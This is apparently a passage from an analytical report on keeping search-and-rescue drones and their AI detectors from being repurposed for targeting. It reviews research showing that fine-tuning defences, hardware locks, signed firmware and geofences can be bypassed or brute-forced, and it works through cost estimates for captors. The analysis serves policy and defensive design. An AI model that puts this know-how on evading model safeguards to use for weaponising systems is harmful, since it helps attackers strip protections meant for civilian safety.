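Protection of only 20%, even in the first row, can still mean that the pictures differ a lot, because the scores compare pictures and even quite different pictures have something in common. In Li and colleagues' samples, the immunized generator fails to reproduce the artist's style when the attack matches the one simulated in training, but recovers it when the attack differs.

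The attack in the second row matters most for a captured drone because it takes no skill. Any attacker would collect their own pictures, and doing so removed about a third of the protection. For MIMA, which immunizes against several artists at once, changing the fine-tuning method reduced average protection from 21% to −5%. Some combinations held up better. CLAMP's protection for one artist fell from 37% to 32% after several changes to the data.

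Recognising car models is the closest of these tasks to recognising military vehicles. For this task, the attacker slightly altered the training pictures to suit the immunized model.

| Forbidden task | Protection left, condition number | Protection left, CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Car models, first set | −2% | 17% |
| Car models, second set | 27% | −9% |
| Dishes | 3% | 3% |
| Flowers | −1% | 5% |

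CLAMP's protection for flowers was 21% against the rehearsed attack. On cars, each method lost all its protection on one set of pictures and kept a fair amount on the other. The two sets pose nearly the same problem, yet a supplier who tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The car tests did not come close to producing a useful recogniser. The attacker retrained only the last layer of a small network, and in the CLAMP comparison even the unprotected model averaged 16% accuracy on the first set of cars and 5% on the second. The tests are evidence that the protection is fragile, but they are little guide to how good a targeting model someone could make.

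Li and colleagues tested on a small scale whether a supplier could strengthen the protection by rehearsing more kinds of attack. They immunized a generator against five wordings of the training captions instead of one, but an attacker who used yet another wording still removed more than half of the protection for most artists. Rehearsing with the attacker's own way of fine-tuning did not restore the protection either. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that a much more varied set of rehearsals might produce resistance that carries over to new attacks. That remains untested at any scale, and each added rehearsal requires more computation.

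### Hundreds of steps, tens of dollars

Inventors of defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, according to Casper and colleagues. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best resistance Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. One step may use several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. All five models with published defences also failed in the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

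Much of the gap can arise without dishonesty, because inventors stop testing when they run out of attacks they can think of, and outsiders try different ones. Buyers of an immunized system should therefore disregard the supplier's own figure until someone with no stake in the system has tried to defeat its protection.

Even at the higher figures, fine-tuning would take little time or money. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The time and cost depend on the model and the equipment. The 10,000-step attempts on filtered models took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Fine-tuning a drone's small perception model should cost less.

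Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning remained vulnerable to methods that need no training.

### Whom the extra cost deters

Defenders of immunization can reasonably reply that it is worth having if it stops most attackers, even if a skilled one can defeat it. No serious researcher promises a model that can't be retrained. Casper and colleagues write that such techniques can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power, who might manage 500 steps of fine-tuning but would never use a large part of what the original training used.

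Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidents from stopping determined attackers, and they consider slower learning useful for preventing accidents. For example, a coastguard might retrain its drone on pictures from its own harbour, some of which happen to show warships. Immunization could keep the drone from picking up an ability nobody meant to teach it. Immunization could also help a supplier show a court that it had taken reasonable care, a motive Tamirisa and colleagues mention too.

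Immunization may also stop a small armed group with one competent programmer and few pictures. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a language model on just 60 examples of biology it had been trained to forget, and its accuracy on the subject rose to 63%. With immunization added, accuracy rose from 26% to only 36%. If that carried over to pictures of military vehicles, someone with only a handful would gain little by retraining the drone's model.

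This argument applies differently to a state. In an invented example, collecting and labeling the pictures to retrain a captured drone costs $50,000, and the computing costs $50. Immunization that makes training take a hundred times as long would raise the computing cost to $5,000, but the total would rise only from $50,050 to $55,000, or about a tenth, because computing was such a small part of it. An army that already has the pictures would pay $5,000 instead of $50, which is still less than many drones cost.

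A state also has to retrain a captured drone's model only once. The field unit that captures the drone can send it to a laboratory for retraining, and the state can then load the retrained weights onto every captured drone of the same type. Any delay also occurs only once, unless the supplier changes the model often enough that the laboratory has to start again.

Immunization could be a serious obstacle for a state only if pictures were scarce and money couldn't quickly fix the shortage, for example with a new vehicle that few people have photographed. But that shortage would hamper the state even without immunization, and it would hamper the state's enemies in the same way.

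Immunization cannot usefully raise the cost of repurposing a model above the cost of training one from scratch, which is the benchmark Deng and colleagues chose. That limit may be very high for a large language model if no comparable model is available to download. It is far lower for a small perception model, and installing somebody else's detector may be cheaper still.

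## Building a system for one mission, and replacing its parts

A supplier can design the whole drone for searching and very little else, instead of protecting a capable model. The drone might have a small detector, report only rough positions, have no face recognition or link to weapons, and be unable to lift cargo. Some of these restrictions would hardly affect rescue work, but others would make the drone noticeably worse at saving people.

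### What each restriction costs the rescuers

A small detector with a short list of categories can't answer questions in words, rank targets or name a class of warship, so it has far fewer abilities that someone could misuse than a general-purpose model does. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) describes one with five categories: person, boat, surfboard, wood and lifebuoy. But someone planning to attack a small boat would also want to detect people and boats.

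Limiting a detector to one mission gives rescuers less flexibility. A five-category detector won't flag a hiker's dropped rucksack, and a detector trained on a narrow set of pictures may fail when conditions change. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) altered two standard sets of search pictures to imitate disaster conditions. When they cut the light to about a twentieth of its original level, none of the three detectors they tested found anyone. In 300 real night-time drone pictures, only 2 of 759 people were found. A thermal camera would help, but it would also make the drone more useful to a strike cell.

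Rough positions would hamper a guided weapon, but they would also slow down a search party. Suppose the drone reports only which square of a grid a person is in. If each side of the square has length *s*, and a team on foot covers a strip of width *w* at speed *v*, searching the whole square takes

*t* = *s*² / (*w* × *v*).

Searching in 20-metre strips at 2 km/h takes 15 minutes for a 100-metre square and 25 hours for a 1-kilometre square. An attacker could search either square far faster by flying a second drone over it. Blurring positions may therefore hurt the rescuers more than the attacker.

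A delay works a little better. In ten minutes, a swimmer drifting at half a metre per second moves 300 metres, while a lorry driving at 50 km/h covers more than 8 kilometres. The delay would spoil most strikes on moving vehicles, but it would also lengthen the search for the swimmer and would not prevent a strike on a parked lorry. The drone also needs its own exact position to fly, so whoever possesses the drone has that information on board, even if the normal display hides it.

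Leaving out the identification of individuals hinders the mission much less, because a rescue crew will pick up whoever is in the water. Search pictures also rarely contain enough detail to identify someone. In an example from the maritime study, the person fills a box of about 23 by 26 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The restriction keeps the drone from looking for a particular person by itself, but someone who has the drone and a closer picture could use a separate service. Wood and colleagues mention the face recognition company Clearview AI, which has offered its services to Ukraine. The company says it has collected 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Clearview's system is also narrow, so limiting a system to a few functions doesn't make it harmless.

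A rescue drone doesn't need a connection to weapons or to fire-control networks, the systems that aim and launch them. Without that connection, a person has to relay a target's position, which can hinder an attack. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) describes this problem in NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign, when the Predator, an American reconnaissance drone, was still unarmed. Controllers could see Serbian tanks in its video but had to describe the surrounding hills and buildings to pilots by radio, which exasperated both controllers and pilots.

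On 14 April the US Air Force ordered inexpensive equipment that would let the drone mark targets for other aircraft, and a crew tested it in flight less than three weeks later. The first strike to use it came on 2 June, seven weeks after the order and the day before Serbia agreed to peace terms.

A drone with no spare lifting capacity can't carry a bomb, but it also can't carry a life raft, so a swimmer it finds has to stay afloat until a boat arrives. The drone can still find targets for other weapons.

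### Chips with the model built in

On an ordinary processor, the weights are data in memory, and anyone who controls the memory can load different ones. A supplier could instead build the detector into the wiring of a chip, where fine-tuning cannot change it. Companies are developing such chips to save time and electricity. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto company that makes them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The first Taalas chip runs the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and SiliconANGLE reports that a finished chip runs the model built into it "and nothing else".

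If so, a country could export these chips without worrying that the buyer would load a military model onto them, a use the blogger falkai suggests in *AI baked into silicon*. However, Bajic, whose company makes the Taalas chip, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it supports fine-tuning through low-rank adapters. These are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, and they need writable memory. falkai expects that breaking into this memory would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model, but that a well-funded group could do it and the method would then spread.

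A supplier could leave the adapters out, but customers usually want some way to adapt a model. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect fixed hardware to need programmable parts beside it to suit particular tasks. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) proposes a chip with every weight fixed and a hybrid that leaves 30–40% of the weights rewritable. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes only the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's calculations, so that a new task needs "a training run rather than a new chip". Whoever has the chip could change much more in some of these designs than in others.

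| Chip | Fixed in the hardware | What the possessor could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exstill | The architecture | All the weights |
| Li's hybrid | 60–70% of the weights | The remaining weights |
| Taalas | The original weights | The adapters |
| Li's full design | All the weights | Nothing on the chip |

Only Li's full design would meet the strict requirement, and it exists as simulations and small prototypes. Li estimates that the masks, the stencils used to print a chip's layers, would cost $2–3 million. Including its share of that cost, a chip holding a language model of 1.1 billion parameters would cost $314 if 10,000 were made and $66 if a million were made. A rescue drone might sell 500 units, in which case masks at $2.5 million would add $5,000 to the cost of each drone, even if its detector needed only a tiny chip.

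Hard-wiring can also save money. For an experimental kind of superconducting circuit, *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) puts the amount of logic needed for programmable weights at 6.8 to 11 times that needed for fixed ones. A supplier might therefore choose fixed weights for commercial reasons and get the mission limit as a by-product. Very large models are harder to hard-wire. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) calculates that the usual method would need more than 200 sets of masks for one such model, and proposes a different wiring method to reduce the number.

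Because the weights are fixed, the supplier can't correct the detector by sending an update. If it turns out to miss people at night, the supplier has to replace the chip in every drone. Taalas says it can put a new model into silicon in about two months, because only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change. That is quick for a chip, but it is a long time for a rescue service to wait for a fix to a known fault.

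Li also estimates that extracting the weights from the proposed chip would cost more than $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying them from ordinary software. The higher cost would protect a company's trade secrets, but someone who wants a targeting model has no particular reason to extract a rescue model.

### The price of a substitute

The possessor of a limited drone can ignore its model and run a different one, on another computer if necessary. They can also buy a different drone. Let *p* be the price of another detector, *i* the cost of making it work with the drone, and *d* the price of an unrestricted drone that can do the same job. Then the repurposing cost obeys

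*C* ≤ min(*p* + *i*, *d*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier has protected the built-in detector so well that retraining it would cost $2 million. An engineer can fit a free substitute detector for $15,000, and a comparable unrestricted drone costs $8,000. *C* is then at most $8,000, however hard the built-in detector is to retrain.

A substitute detector for ordinary people and vehicles costs almost nothing. Deng and colleagues point out that companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia have released large numbers of trained models on public websites. Rescue researchers use them too. For the field test in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), the developers further trained an existing detector on pictures from their own flights.

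The pictures needed for such training are also public. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) surveys image collections for training models to find people from the air, many of them gathered for search and rescue. Some contain thermal images and some show swimmers. Venkat and Anjali cite a collection of labelled colour and thermal pictures for wilderness searches. Withdrawing these collections would hurt rescue research and would not remove the copies people already have.

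*GLIDE* (2025), a rescue system in which drones scout ahead of a ground vehicle, illustrates how little a rescue detector differs from a general one. Its developers took a public detector, trained it further on public aerial pictures, and optimised it to process 30 images a second on a small onboard computer. Separate software then relabels the people it detects as "victims" and the vehicles as obstacles that the ground vehicle can't drive through. The detector's task of finding people and vehicles would be the same whatever the software called them.

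Free substitutes have limits. The rescue collections contain people, boats and cars, so a detector trained on them is unlikely to tell one type of tank from another. Good pictures of military vehicles remain scarce. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's weak results in darkness came from public rescue data, and a possessor who relied on the same data would probably have the same problem. Fitting a new detector can also take work. In the wilderness field test, the drone's flight path depended partly on how well the detector performed, so a replacement might make the drone search badly until someone adjusted the rest of the software. Open-weight language models could help with some of these problems, and they already help somewhat with finding people.

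By the same argument, a supplier contributes little to an attack if the attacker could have bought an equally good drone for $8,000, because the limited drone saved the attacker at most that amount. This reasoning is weaker for a large, long-range aircraft, which few sellers would supply at any price. In that case *d* is very high, and the ceiling on *C* is *p* + *i*. With *p* near zero, the ceiling depends almost entirely on *i*, the cost of fitting the substitute, which hardware locks against other software are meant to raise.

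### Three aircraft that changed role

The Predator had been a reconnaissance aircraft for years before anyone armed it. It first deployed in July 1995, from Albania (Thompson, 2018, *Sun setting the MQ-1 Predator*). Even unarmed, it was part of plans for a strike. Whittle writes that in September 2000 it twice filmed a man in Afghanistan who appeared to be Osama bin Laden. The hope was that submarines would fire cruise missiles if it found him, but no submarine was in position at the second sighting. The lack of a weapon on board may well have prevented an attack, and it gave the CIA a strong reason to want the aircraft armed.

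By then the Air Force was already working on it. General John Jumper had ordered it on 21 June 2000, with a budget that soon came to $3 million. The drone fired its first live missile in flight eight months later, on 21 February 2001, and its first in combat on 7 October. The original design made this easier, because the manufacturer had thought about weapons from the beginning and had built attachment points for payloads into the wings, although these needed strengthening. A Predator without them would have taken more work to arm, but Whittle's account gives no reason to think that the Air Force would have given up.

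Legal questions delayed the project longer than many of the engineering problems did. Work stopped for ten days while the Air Force waited for approval from Congress, then for another nine and a half weeks while officials decided whether an armed Predator would count as a cruise missile under a 1987 arms control treaty. The two delays took up almost a third of the eight months. These legal rules caused delays because the Air Force had to obey them, which someone who captured the system would not have to do.

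Iran captured an American surveillance drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, after it came down there in December 2011. The Aviationist (2026) reports an Iranian engineer's claim that Iran had misled the drone's navigation, but adds that the drone may have malfunctioned. Iran published video recovered from it in February 2013 and displayed a copy of the drone in May 2014. In October 2016, less than five years after the crash, Iran released photographs of an attack version.

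The photographs are not conclusive evidence that these copies were armed. Janes found it unclear how the supposedly armed versions carried their weapons and noted that one, displayed with four missiles, had no apparent targeting system. The best confirmation comes from Israel, which shot down a derivative of the RQ-170 in February 2018 and later said that it was "armed with explosives". Israel is an interested party, but it was describing an aircraft it had shot down in its own airspace.

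The captured aircraft was built for targeting as well as surveillance, according to The Aviationist. It had no known mission limit for Iran to defeat. The case is still relevant to replacement because Iran built new aircraft modelled on the captured one, and a restriction in the original's software would not have affected aircraft that ran other software.

In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have used consumer quadcopters since 2022 to find targets, direct artillery and drop grenades. Manufacturers sell these small drones for taking pictures, with no link to weapons and no cargo hold, so they already meet several of the restrictions a supplier might put on a rescue drone. The Chinese manufacturer DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through other sellers. For short-range work, *d* is therefore often no more than a few thousand dollars.

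### Who would still find a narrow design in the way

Supporters of narrow design can accept all this and still argue that a narrow system slows casual misuse, makes conversion visible and has fewer abilities to misuse. How true this is depends on who is using the drone.

It is largely true for a careless operator, who won't fit another computer to the drone and can't pass on a person's identity or an exact position that the drone never displays. The protection is incomplete, because the operator can still read out whatever the rescue team needs to see. But each missing function means the operator would have to organise what could otherwise be a casual favour.

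An unauthorised user is in much the same position. Someone with a stolen login to a general-purpose model could get help with many parts of the targeting cycle, whereas a five-category detector would give them pictures of people and boats.

The benefits of a narrow design mostly disappear when someone captures the drone or receives it later, because they can take the time to replace the detector without the supplier noticing. A small group without an engineer may still find the work too difficult, but it could buy a quadcopter instead. A narrow design gives a state a reason to use the airframe and discard the software.

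The military that owns the drone can replace parts as easily as a captor can, but unlike a captor, it could face consequences if others see the change. It may depend on the supplier for repairs, or it may have promised a government that the drone will stay unarmed, a promise that missiles under a wing would visibly break. Even visible weapons can go unnoticed if nobody is paying attention. The Predator's manufacturer announced the first missile test in a news release in February 2001, yet Whittle writes that leading experts did not realise how far armed drones had come until the press reported on them several weeks into the war in Afghanistan. A replacement detector is much harder to notice because it can run on the same computer and use the same camera, leaving the outside of the drone unchanged.

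## Hardware interlocks and models tied to a device

Fitting a drone with a substitute detector takes more work if the drone's own computer runs only approved software. A supplier can try to enforce this with an *interlock*, a physical or electronic device that blocks a function unless set conditions are met. A microwave oven's interlock, for example, cuts the power when the door opens. On a military system, the condition might be a code, a location or a valid signature on the software.

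### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), keep anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. The US had stationed many of its nuclear weapons in allied European countries, partly under the control of the host country's forces, and officials worried that an ally might use one or that Soviet troops might overrun a base. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies as the threats PALs guard against, and writes that concern about allies was the original motivation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for every US nuclear weapon in Europe, at a cost of $23 million.

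The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks that blocked a circuit or closed off a control panel. Some later designs encrypt information that the weapon needs in order to detonate properly, so the weapon doesn't work if someone cuts out the lock. Later PALs also allow only a few wrong codes before they lock up or disable the weapon. The details are secret, but Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Some weapons also have an interlock that needs no code and permits arming only after its sensors have registered the accelerations of a real flight in the right order.

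The US military resisted PALs for years because it feared they would malfunction in a crisis and reduce its independence. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, which doesn't directly contradict Blair's account. If Blair was right, the locks were installed but gave almost no protection, because the organisation that held the missiles didn't want the locks.

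### A million codes and ten tries

Suppose a lock has a six-digit code, so there are *N* = 1,000,000 possibilities, and it disables the weapon after *t* = 10 wrong guesses. Someone who guesses at random, never repeating a code, succeeds with probability

*t* / *N* = 10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Without the limit on tries, a person who entered a code every ten seconds would take 58 days on average to find the right one. The limit therefore adds more to this lock's security than the length of the code does.

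An army that captures a hundred drones with the same type of lock gets a thousand guesses, ten per drone. This raises its chance of unlocking at least one to about 1 in 1,000, whether the drones share a code or each has its own. A correct guess unlocks all hundred drones if they share a code, but only one if the codes are different.

All these figures assume that the possessor can only guess. Someone with a laboratory and plenty of time can study the lock for flaws or replace the part it controls, so the 1 in 100,000 figure doesn't measure how hard the weapon is for them to use.

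### The Soviet weapons in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, then the third-largest arsenal in the world. Moscow had the codes and ran the command system, and whether Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons is still disputed.

Sceptics argue that Ukraine could not have launched the missiles without Moscow, and that it lacked the industry to maintain warheads, which deteriorate with age. But Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, and their engineers, with physical possession of the weapons and no fixed deadline, might eventually have replaced the controls or used the nuclear material in new warheads. This would have been expensive and would probably have isolated the country. Nobody found out whether it would have worked, because Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up, and the last warheads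 left for Russia in 1996.

Both sides can accept that Ukraine could not have used the weapons immediately. The locks and the command system created a delay that diplomats used. A drone supplier can also hope for a delay, but its position is weaker because a search drone, unlike a warhead, has several cheap substitutes.

### How a drone can refuse other software

A supplier who wants a drone to run only approved software, and to keep its model secret, can combine several protections:

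1. The supplier signs the drone's firmware, the built-in software that operates the hardware. Signing uses a secret key to compute a number from the software. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, and changing even one character of the software makes the check fail.
2. When the drone starts up, a small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature and stops if it is wrong. This is secure boot. The chip can also store the lowest version number it will accept, so that the possessor can't go back to an older version with a known fault.
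3. The drone stores the model's weights in encrypted form. Someone who copies the storage gets meaningless data.
4. The chip sends the supplier's server an *attestation*, a signed report stating which software it is running. The server compares the report with its list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.
5. The key goes to a protected area of the chip, which other software on the drone cannot read. The weights become readable only there.

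Most of this already exists. *Amulet* (2025) describes the exchange of report and key for ordinary users' devices. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has secure boot, attestation and keys fused in at manufacture.

A coastguard could get the key at its base before each flight, since the drone may lose its link at sea. The supplier then has to decide whether the chip keeps the key when the power fails. If the chip loses it, a captor who finds the drone switched off has only encrypted weights, but a drone that restarts over the water can no longer recognise a swimmer. Keeping the key lets the drone recover by itself, but also lets a captor use it.

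*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) explains that the protected area on a small device usually has little memory, so most designs run only part of the model inside it and leave the rest exposed. If the supplier started from a public model, as rescue researchers often do, an attacker can use that model to help work out the hidden part. *Amulet* instead disguises the weights before a faster, unprotected processor works with them.

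The table combines Oesch and colleagues' assessment of these protections with what each would mean for a search drone.

| Protection | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with a version check | Running other software on the drone's own chip | Misuse of the approved software |
| Encrypted weights | Copying the model from storage | Reading the weights while the model runs, on some chips |
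| Protected area of the chip | Spying by other software on the drone | Physical attacks, to an extent that varies by chip |
| Attestation | Getting the key after altering the software | Whatever happens after the chip sends its report |

Researchers have defeated some commercial chip protections through physical access and some through software alone. Oesch and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a device is secure to state how much time, how much equipment and how many captured devices they assume the attacker has. They distinguish an attacker who holds a device and can read its storage or measure its power use from a laboratory that can open up the chip. A field unit and the state laboratory that supports it differ in about the same way.

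For a mission limit, signed firmware is the most useful of these protections because it keeps a substitute detector off the drone's computer. Whoever has the drone can still install another computer. Suppose the need to do so raises the cost of installing a free detector from $15,000, as in the earlier example, to $60,000. Buying an unrestricted drone instead would still cost $8,000, so the lock could add the full $45,000 to the cost of repurposing only for aircraft that are hard to buy.

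### Locking a model to a chip

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) looks for lower-overhead ways to make a model useless on unapproved hardware. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other chips, while a hard lock scrambles the weights so that only an approved chip can unscramble them.

Some chips save work by running models with part of the weights set to zero, and one soft lock exploits this. The researchers trained a picture classifier to work in one form and fail in another. It was right 93% of the time in the approved form, as good as before, and about 10% of the time with a quarter of its weights set to zero, which is no better than guessing. Another lock relied on chips storing numbers in different formats. One version of it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on the approved hardware and by only another 6 points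 on the unapproved kind.

Unapproved hardware can also imitate the approved kind. When Clifford and colleagues tried this with a language model, the model took about twice as long to process its input. That delay might ruin a commercial service, but many people with a stolen model would accept it. Someone with suitable training data can also retrain the model, which in some tests recovered most of the lost accuracy after about five passes through the data. In other tests, the model never fully recovered.

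For the hard locks, the researchers measured a fingerprint of the chip and used it as the key. One fingerprint, the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do a long series of additions, has at most 20 bits. That allows about 1.05 million possibilities, roughly as many as the six-digit lock, but with no limit on tries. Based on the computing times they report for a small test model, one processor could try every possibility in 3.6 days. Their more computationally demanding scrambling method forces an attacker to run the model after each guess to see whether it works, which raises the time to 33 days, or about eight hours with a hundred processors. Different graphics cards built around the same chip gave the same fingerprint, so anyone who can buy such a card can get the key.

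A better fingerprint comes from the pattern in which a chip's memory cells happen to start up. It can supply more than 256 bits, too many to guess. Clifford and colleagues judge that someone who has the locked model but not the chip could not feasibly break this lock.

Hardware locks are meant to stop a thief who copies the model file but leaves the machine behind. Someone who captures the machine has both, and Clifford and colleagues write that the locks do not protect against a person who physically holds the approved hardware. They add that none of the locks provides security on its own. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help safety only in niche applications, partly because it requires specialised, secure hardware.

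Oesch and colleagues distinguish between copying a locked model, recovering its usable weights and continuing to use the device. A lock may prevent copying without preventing the other two. For a search drone, continued use is the main worry, because a captor who wants to find people can leave the model on the device and point the camera somewhere else. The lock would at least make it harder for the captor to fine-tune the model to recognise tanks.

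### Chips that enforce rules

A more ambitious proposal would have the hardware check what the model is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could prove claims about how people use the chip, or block uses that break a set of rules. Changing the rules could require signatures from several governments. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys and, if designed to, destroyed the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

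The guarantee processor could also require a licence that expires. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because whoever holds the chip can block a shutdown signal but cannot forge a renewal. If an enemy captured a drone with a 30-day licence at a random moment, the captor could use it for 15 days on average. A one-day licence would cut that to 12 hours, but it would also ground the drones of a coastguard station that lost its connection in a storm. A military buyer may regard the supplier's power to withhold renewals as a security risk.

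Petrie and colleagues wrote the proposal mainly for the large data centres where companies train leading models. They expect it to govern only work that needs enormous computing power, since determined people can always find some unrestricted chips. A drone's detector needs very little computing power. They do mention military drones, where the hardware might verify which constraints the supplier had programmed into the system, but they call this use more speculative and think it very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps out the chip when a conflict begins.

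They concede a limit that better engineering would not remove. Misuse often depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip, and the chip has no information about that. Their example is a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which people could use to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Similarly, a swimmer's coordinates could be used for a rescue or an attack.

Nobody has built the full system. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and placed built-in off-switches among those that still need research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that chips with built-in protection would displace the others in leading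 AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

The enclosure is a weak point even in a guarded building. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. A drone is less suited to such an enclosure because every sensor and backup battery adds weight. Protecting a chip against someone who measures its power use also makes the chip larger, slower or both. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which this protection multiplied the product of chip area and delay by about five.

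False alarms are another problem. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set off a tamper alarm on purpose may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor when somebody needs it. If a rescue drone erased its model after every hard landing, captors couldn't recover the model, but the drone would be nearly useless to a mountain rescue team.

### Geofencing

Civilian drones have had a simple location interlock, called *geofencing*, for more than a decade. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not take off in a forbidden area or fly into one. DJI, the largest manufacturer of consumer drones, introduced geofencing voluntarily to keep its drones away from places like airports. In 2017 the company extended the forbidden areas to cover much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping explosives from small drones. That same year, hobbyists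 reported removing the restrictions from some models.

In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing no-fly zones in the United States. Its drones there now show a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the decision belongs to the operator, who is legally responsible for the flight, and that authorities now have other tools, such as the identification signal most drones must broadcast. The US Federal Aviation Administration had never required manufacturers to use geofencing.

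This may be a sensible policy for airspace, but it also shows that a limit can disappear without anyone defeating it, because the supplier dropped this one with a software update. A state that buys or licenses drones because of their geofence is relying on the supplier's future policy as well as its engineering, unless a contract or law obliges the supplier to keep the geofence.

Geofencing might still suit a coastguard's drone better than a code would. If the drone could fly only over home waters, anyone who captured it would have to defeat the restriction before using it on another front. But the geofence would also stop the coastguard from using the drone to follow a drifting lifeboat across the boundary, and it would not restrict a captor if the war reached the same coast.

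A fence that relies on satellite signals also depends on those signals being genuine. Ansari describes a check for data-centre chips that is harder to deceive. A trusted station sends the chip a question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time *T* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance *D* to the chip obeys

*D* ≤ *c* × *T* / 2.

If a chip replies to a signal within one millisecond, it is no more than 150 km from the sender. Whoever holds the chip can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method is usually accurate only to about the country level, according to Petrie and colleagues. It also needs a connection, which a captor would cut first. The drone would therefore have to refuse to fly without the check, but then a storm that cut the connection might also ground a rescue service's drones.

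### Why military engineers aim for delay

Armed forces have long expected to lose equipment to enemies, and they call protecting its secrets *anti-tamper*. The US Defense Department describes it as engineering to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology. Delay is often enough, because many military secrets lose their value over time. A radio key that changes every day needs protection for only a day, while the details of a sensor may need it for several years, until a new version replaces the sensor or the other side develops its own.

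Published cases rarely show how much delay the protection caused. Iran captured an RQ-170 drone and released its video 14 months later. Its engineers may have needed all that time to recover the video, or Iran may have waited for a convenient moment to release it.

An ability to find people doesn't go out of date the way a secret does. A captor who needs a year to defeat the lock on a search drone still gets a detector that recognises people and lorries. Delay therefore protects a secret better than it protects a mission limit. It still helps if the war ends before the lock is defeated, or if the captor wanted the drone for an attack the next day and has no other aircraft to use.

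As with retraining a captured model, the captor may have to do most of the work only once. If it costs *F* to find a way past the protection and *m* to apply it to each drone, then for *n* drones the cost per drone is

*F* / *n* + *m*.

Suppose *F* is $2 million and *m* is $500. Converting one drone costs $2,000,500, but the average cost falls to $20,500 per drone for 100 drones and $2,500 for 1,000. At 267 drones, it drops below the $8,000 price of an unrestricted drone. Defeating the protection may therefore be a modest expense for an army that captures hundreds of drones, even though it would be very expensive for a single drone.

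Suppliers can try to keep *m* high by making the drones differ. Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device its own credentials and suggest varying the model between devices, so that an attack on one may not work on the next. They warn that this helps little if all the devices share a software flaw, and that it probably helps less as the attacker captures more devices. If a supplier learns of a drone's capture, it can stop sending that drone keys and updates, but it cannot recall weights already extracted.

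### Locking the weapon but not the picture

The search drone's life-raft hatch could have an interlock that opens it only over water and only for the supplier's own container. The interlock would be worth having because it would keep a careless or unauthorised user from dropping grenades instead. To drop them, a captor's engineers would have to modify or replace the hatch.

The interlock would not affect the camera, so the drone could still find targets for other weapons with its hatch shut, as the unarmed Predators did over Kosovo. A permissive action link (PAL) controls a nuclear weapon effectively because the weapon itself does the damage and the lock doesn't have to allow any peaceful detonations. The search drone is dangerous because it can report a person's position, which it must do to perform its job.

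A supplier could restrict who receives the position by having the drone encrypt its pictures and coordinates so that only the coastguard's own terminal can read them. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor would similarly encrypt data for a particular recipient. Someone who captured the drone without the terminal would get little from its normal data link, and would have to break the encryption or connect directly to the camera. But a military that bought the system would also have the terminal, and could pass the coordinates on.

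## Keeping the model on the supplier's servers

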